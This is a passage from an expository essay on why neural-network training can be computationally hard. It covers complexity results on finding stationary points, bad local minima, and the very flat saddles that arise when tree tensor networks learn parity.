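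The conjecture about GapSVP also concerns polynomial time, so the new algorithms do not refute it either. But new mathematics could undermine it, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography are a reason not to treat it as certain. If GapSVP turned out to be easy, the third row of the table would lose its support, but the second row would not change.

### From theorists' distributions to natural data

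No row of the table describes natural data, because theorists chose every distribution in it. Photographs and pages of text do not resemble lists of independent Gaussian numbers, and the rule that connects a photograph to its label does not come from randomly drawn weights.

One proposal is that natural inputs lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the data have coordinates. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) shows that learning can stay hard on such a surface, even if it is only gently curved. If the surface is also small enough for the examples to cover it, a learner can copy the label of the nearest example. The size of the surface is therefore more relevant than its dimension, and for photographs it is much harder to estimate.

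A more direct approach, based on Shamir's theorem, is to measure how much the gradient depends on the target. For waves and parities, this dependence shrinks exponentially as the problem grows. An experimenter could keep a set of photographs and a network fixed, label the photographs in many ways that people care about, and measure how much the gradient differs from one labelling to the next. Repeating this at several stages of training and for problems of increasing size would show whether the difference shrinks exponentially or only as a modest power of the size. If it shrinks only as a modest power, natural tasks would fall outside the hard cases because they lack the exponential shrinkage that the theorems rely on.

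"Size" would need a careful definition, because a sharper photograph has more pixels without being harder to label. A better measure would be the number of separate parts the label depends on, like the number of images in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' experiment with lines. The experimenter could also have a wave-shaped network label the photographs. If training failed on those labels but succeeded on the natural ones, the natural labels would be what made the task learnable, not the photographs.

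Such a measurement would have a bias that is hard to remove. People mostly collect labels for tasks they can do themselves, and nobody publishes a dataset for a pattern that neither people nor machines have noticed. The sample of natural tasks would therefore lean towards learnable ones, and the results would not show how many unlearnable patterns the same photographs contain.

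## Does gradient descent get stuck, and where?

Gradient descent can fail to learn a parity or a wave that the network is able to compute. It might stop at a point with a high loss, or it might keep moving too slowly to reduce the loss much. The difference matters because a common explanation for the success of deep learning is that the loss surface, which plots the loss as a height above every setting of the weights, has no points where gradient descent would stop with a high loss.

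### Reaching a point where gradient descent stops

The weakest goal is to reach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, or at least an approximately stationary point, where the gradient's length is below some small $\epsilon$. Hollender and Zampetakis (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization*, recall the textbook argument that gradient descent always reaches an approximately stationary point. Suppose the loss starts at $B$, cannot go below zero, and has a gradient that changes at a rate of at most $L$. As long as the gradient is longer than $\epsilon$, a step of size $1/L$ lowers the loss by at least $\epsilon^2/(2L)$, so this can happen at most $2LB/\epsilon^2$ times. With $L = B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, gradient descent needs at most 20,000 steps, regardless of the number of weights. The argument assumes a smooth loss, so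 it does not strictly cover ReLU networks, whose loss has kinks.

The theorem of Fearnley and colleagues seems to contradict this, because it implies that stopping points are hard to find. It concerns gradient descent on a bounded region, which also stops at the edge if the next step would leave the region. Such a stopping point always exists and is quick to check, so finding one cannot be NP-hard unless every "no" answer to an NP problem also has a quickly checkable proof. Theorists therefore measure the difficulty with other complexity classes.

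PLS, short for polynomial local search, is a class of problems about improving a score. An example has $2^{100}$ options, each with a score, and a rule that leads from each option to another. The task is to find an option from which the rule does not lead to a better score. One must exist, because the score cannot keep improving forever, but reaching one by following the rule could take an astronomical number of steps.

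PPAD is a class of problems about following paths. In a typical example, one-way roads join $2^{100}$ places, with at most one road into each place and one out of it. Given a place where a path starts, the task is to find either a place where a path ends or another place where one starts. Every path that starts must end, but it may be extremely long.

Finding a point where gradient descent stops is a problem in both PLS and PPAD. It is in PLS because the loss serves as the score. A gradient descent step also maps the region continuously to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem at least one point stays where it is. Finding such a fixed point is a PPAD problem.

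Fearnley and colleagues proved that finding a stopping point is as hard as any problem that belongs to both PPAD and PLS, even with only two weights, each between 0 and 1. Their proof draws the paths of a PPAD problem on a square and shapes the loss so that it falls along some stretches and rises along others. Gradient descent can then stop only at solutions to that problem or where a falling stretch meets a rising one. At each of those meeting points they build a labyrinth that encodes a PLS problem, so that gradient descent can stop there only at a solution to that problem. Every stopping point therefore gives a solution to one of the two problems. The theorem also implies that the intersection of PPAD and PLS equals CLS (continuous local search), a class that Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined in 2011 and believed to be smaller.

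The theorem is consistent with the textbook bound because its hard cases need exponentially small errors or exponentially steep functions. Writing down an error of $2^{-100}$ takes only about 100 binary digits, so an efficient algorithm would have to finish in time polynomial in 100. Under the textbook bound, gradient descent could take $2^{200}$ steps, which is more than $10^{60}$. If the error is moderate, such as a gradient of length 0.01, and the function is not too steep, gradient descent is efficient even with many weights, and the theorem is not an obstacle.

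Hollender and Zampetakis showed that finding a point with a tiny gradient is harder when the weights can take any value than when they are confined to a bounded region. With two or more unbounded weights, the problem is as hard as any in PLS.

### Real training losses

The functions in these proofs are arbitrary calculations, not losses of neural networks. Yan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning*, proved a similar result for a loss that engineers use. The triplet loss, which the face-recognition system FaceNet made popular, trains a model $f$ to place an example $x$ closer to a similar example $y$ than to a dissimilar one $z$:

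$$\max\big\{\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2 - \|f(x)-f(z)\|^2 + \alpha,\; 0\big\}.$$

If a model places two photographs of Ann at 0.2 and 0.3 on a line and a photograph of Bob at 0.9, and the margin $\alpha$ is 0.5, the triplet loss is $0.01 - 0.49 + 0.5 = 0.02$. Yan and colleagues proved that finding a stationary point of a weighted sum of such losses is CLS-hard, even if the model only assigns each item a number between 0 and 1.

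This result probably has little effect on ordinary training either. If the margin is at least 1, the expression in the formula is never negative for positions between 0 and 1, so the loss is a smooth quadratic and the textbook bound applies. Hard cases with such margins must involve extremely small errors or extremely large weights on some triplets. Neither theorem covers the squared loss of an ordinary network or the next-token loss of a language model.

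For ReLU networks, it can be hard to recognise a stationary point. A ReLU has slope 0 on one side of its kink and slope 1 on the other, so at a kink one has to check whether the loss falls in any direction. With 50 weights there are $2^{50}$ combinations of increases and decreases, and the loss might fall for only one of them. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that one version of this test is co-NP-hard for a small convolutional network. *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (Ye, 2026) shows that the difficulty grows quickly with the number of weights, under an assumption that the refutation of ETH does not disprove. Engineers don't need this test to train a network, because they stop when the loss is low enough or the budget runs out.

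### Bad local minima

A stationary point can be a bad local minimum or a saddle point. At a local minimum, no nearby point has a lower loss, and the minimum is bad if a lower loss exists elsewhere. At a saddle point, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

The two-weight network from the beginning, $f(x) = v\cdot\max(0, wx)$, has bad local minima. At one of them, $w=-1$, $v=1$, gradient descent stays at a loss of 10 because small changes to the weights leave the output at 0 on both examples.

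A path that never goes uphill still leads out. Raising $w$ from −1 to 0 keeps the loss at 10, and raising it from 0 to 2 lowers the loss to 0. Theorists say that a surface has no bad valleys if such a path to a lower loss exists from every point that is not optimal. This guarantee is weaker than having no bad local minima, and it doesn't help gradient descent here, because the loss is flat at the start of the path.

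If we remove the ReLU, the bad local minima disappear. The network becomes $f(x) = vwx$, and its loss is $\frac52(vw-2)^2$. The only stationary point with a loss above 0 is $v=w=0$. It is a saddle, since raising both weights to a small $s$ lowers the loss from 10 to about $10 - 10s^2$. According to Furman and colleagues, Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that linear networks with one hidden layer and squared loss have no bad local minima, and Kawaguchi later extended this to any depth. But a linear network can compute only linear functions, so it cannot represent parities or other targets that are hard for gradient descent to learn.

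Nonlinear networks can have bad local minima at realistic sizes too. Safran and Shamir (2018, cited by Furman and colleagues) found that they are common in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Theorists have proved that many types of very wide network have no bad valleys, but those proofs assume extreme over-specification.

### Tree tensor networks

Some researchers attribute the success of gradient descent to the shape of the loss surface, and hope that practical networks, like linear ones, have few bad local minima. Furman and colleagues asked whether the absence of bad local minima would be enough to make learning easy. They needed a model that can compute hard targets but is simple enough to analyse.

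A tree tensor network is a tree of nodes, each of which holds a table of weights. A node with two incoming lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, outputs the list

$$c_k = \sum_{i,j} W_{ijk}\,a_i\,b_j$$

and passes it to the next node towards the root. If every node had a single input, this would be a deep linear network. Because the nodes multiply their inputs together, the tree can compute functions that are not linear.

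In particular, a tree can compute logical formulas. The list $(1,0)$ represents "false" and $(0,1)$ represents "true", with positions numbered 0 and 1. For an "and" gate, $W_{ijk}$ is 1 if $k$ equals "$i$ and $j$" and 0 otherwise. If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, the only nonzero product is $a_1b_0$. Since "1 and 0" is 0, the output has its 1 in position 0, which means "false". Any other gate works the same way, so a tree can compute every formula in which each variable appears once. The formula "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or ($x_3$ and $x_4$)" takes three nodes with eight weights each.

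A tree of 31 nodes can compute the parity of 32 bits, with each node outputting "true" if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The tree has 248 weights in total. Since a tree can compute every parity, Kearns's theorem applies to these small networks too.

Furman and colleagues proved that if some setting of the weights computes the target exactly, every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum with a loss of 0. A setting of the weights is minimum-norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squares. In the linear network $vwx$, the weights $(v,w)=(1,2)$ and $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$ both give $vw=2$, but their sums of squares are 5 and 4, and only the second pair is minimum-norm.

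This condition fits training reasonably well. If training starts at a minimum-norm point and takes infinitely small steps, it stays at minimum-norm points. A penalty on the squares of the weights, which engineers often add anyway, pushes training from other starting points towards the condition. Without the condition there may be bad local minima, but still no bad valleys. Furman and colleagues checked the main theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

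The proof starts from a stationary point with a loss above 0. At a minimum-norm point of this kind, some connected group of $N$ nodes must have unused capacity to pass on a signal. Changing one of these nodes alone has no effect, because its neighbours do not pass on the new signal. Changing all $N$ by a small amount $t$ alters the output in proportion to $t^N$, and one can choose the change so that the loss falls. The point is therefore not a local minimum. But if $N$ is large, $t^N$ is tiny, so the loss falls very slowly at first.

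### How flat a saddle can be

For 32-bit parity, Furman and colleagues examined the point where all 248 weights equal 1/2. Every node then ignores its inputs, and the network assigns 1/2 to both "true" and "false". The loss, which is half the mean squared error, is 1/8, and the gradient is exactly zero.

We can calculate the loss on the straight line from this point to the correct weights, which are all 0 or 1. After a fraction $t$ of the way, each weight is either $(1+t)/2$ or $(1-t)/2$, and each node acts like a faulty gate that gives the right answer with probability $(1+t)/2$. The final answer is right if an even number of the 31 gates fail, which has probability $(1+t^{31})/2$. The loss is therefore

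$$\frac{(1-t^{31})^2}{8}.$$

| Fraction of the way | Values of the weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.1249999999 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.116 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 and 0.995 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |

Halfway to the solution, the loss has fallen by about one part in a billion, which is too little for 32-bit arithmetic to register.

Other routes might be less flat, but Furman and colleagues proved a limit. They showed that the point is a saddle of order at least $n/2$ for $n$ input bits, so at a small distance $r$ from it, the loss can have fallen by at most $C\,r^{\,n/2+1}$ for some constant $C$, whose size the theorem doesn't give. With 32 bits the exponent is 17, so halving the distance makes this bound $2^{17}$, or 131,072, times smaller. At an ordinary saddle, where the loss falls like $r^2$, halving the distance makes the drop only four times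 smaller. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the true order is $n-2$, which would match the exponent of 31 on the straight line, and they checked this numerically for 4 and 8 bits.

Such flatness could make gradient descent extremely slow. Suppose the loss falls like $s^k$ along the way out, and training starts at $s = 0.1$ with infinitely small steps. If time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, reaching $s=1$ takes about 1 unit for $k=2$ and about four trillion for $k=17$.

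This calculation describes one route from one point. The noise in SGD could push the weights away from the saddle, and they would not have to climb first, as they would at a local minimum. Furman and colleagues argue that very flat saddles can still slow SGD down, but they have not proved it. They also have not shown that training from random weights passes near this saddle, so it is only a plausible explanation of how gradient descent fails on these networks.

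### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee about local minima is fragile. Furman and colleagues give or cite a counterexample for each of its main assumptions:

- *The network can compute the target exactly.* Without this, even the simplest branching trees can have bad local minima. Real data rarely meet the condition, and text never does.
- *The loss is the squared loss.* With other losses, even linear networks can have bad stationary points if the hidden layer is narrow. Language models use a different loss.
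- *The network is a tree.* Networks whose nodes form a ring can have bad local minima, even if they are much larger than the target requires. Ordinary networks contain many loops, because each neuron sends its output to many others.
- *The weights are minimum-norm.* Furman and colleagues construct a bad local minimum in a tree of four nodes, where the sum of the squared weights is 14 although 8 would be enough for the same output.

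The theorem also concerns the loss averaged over all possible inputs, not the loss on a finite dataset. It therefore does not show that the loss surfaces of practical networks lack bad local minima.

The main conclusion requires much less, because one example is enough to show that a loss surface can be good even when the target is hard. Parity on tree tensor networks is an example because it satisfies every assumption.

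### An incomplete explanation

Proving that neural network loss surfaces have no bad local minima would therefore not be enough to explain the success of deep learning, because training could still fail by moving too slowly.

A guarantee of reaching a stationary point explains even less. On Shamir's wave-shaped targets, the gradient is close to zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent reaches an approximate stationary point almost immediately, while its loss is still close to that of a model that has learned nothing.

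A fuller explanation would have to show that on natural data, gradient descent doesn't encounter saddles as flat as the one for parity. In the proof for tree tensor networks, the flatness of the way out of a saddle depends on how many nodes must change together. Furman and colleagues note a similar result by Abbe and colleagues, in which the length of a plateau depends on how many new variables the network must find at once. These results suggest that if natural targets let a network improve by changing a few parts at a time, its saddles would be less flat and gradient descent would pass them quickly.

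Researchers could test this in ordinary training runs where the loss levels off and later falls again. They could return to the plateau and measure how the loss changes along the route that training eventually took. A drop proportional to the square of the distance would indicate an ordinary saddle, while a drop proportional to a much higher power would indicate the kind of flatness that parity produces. The test would miss the most serious cases, where training never leaves the plateau, because there would be no route to measure.
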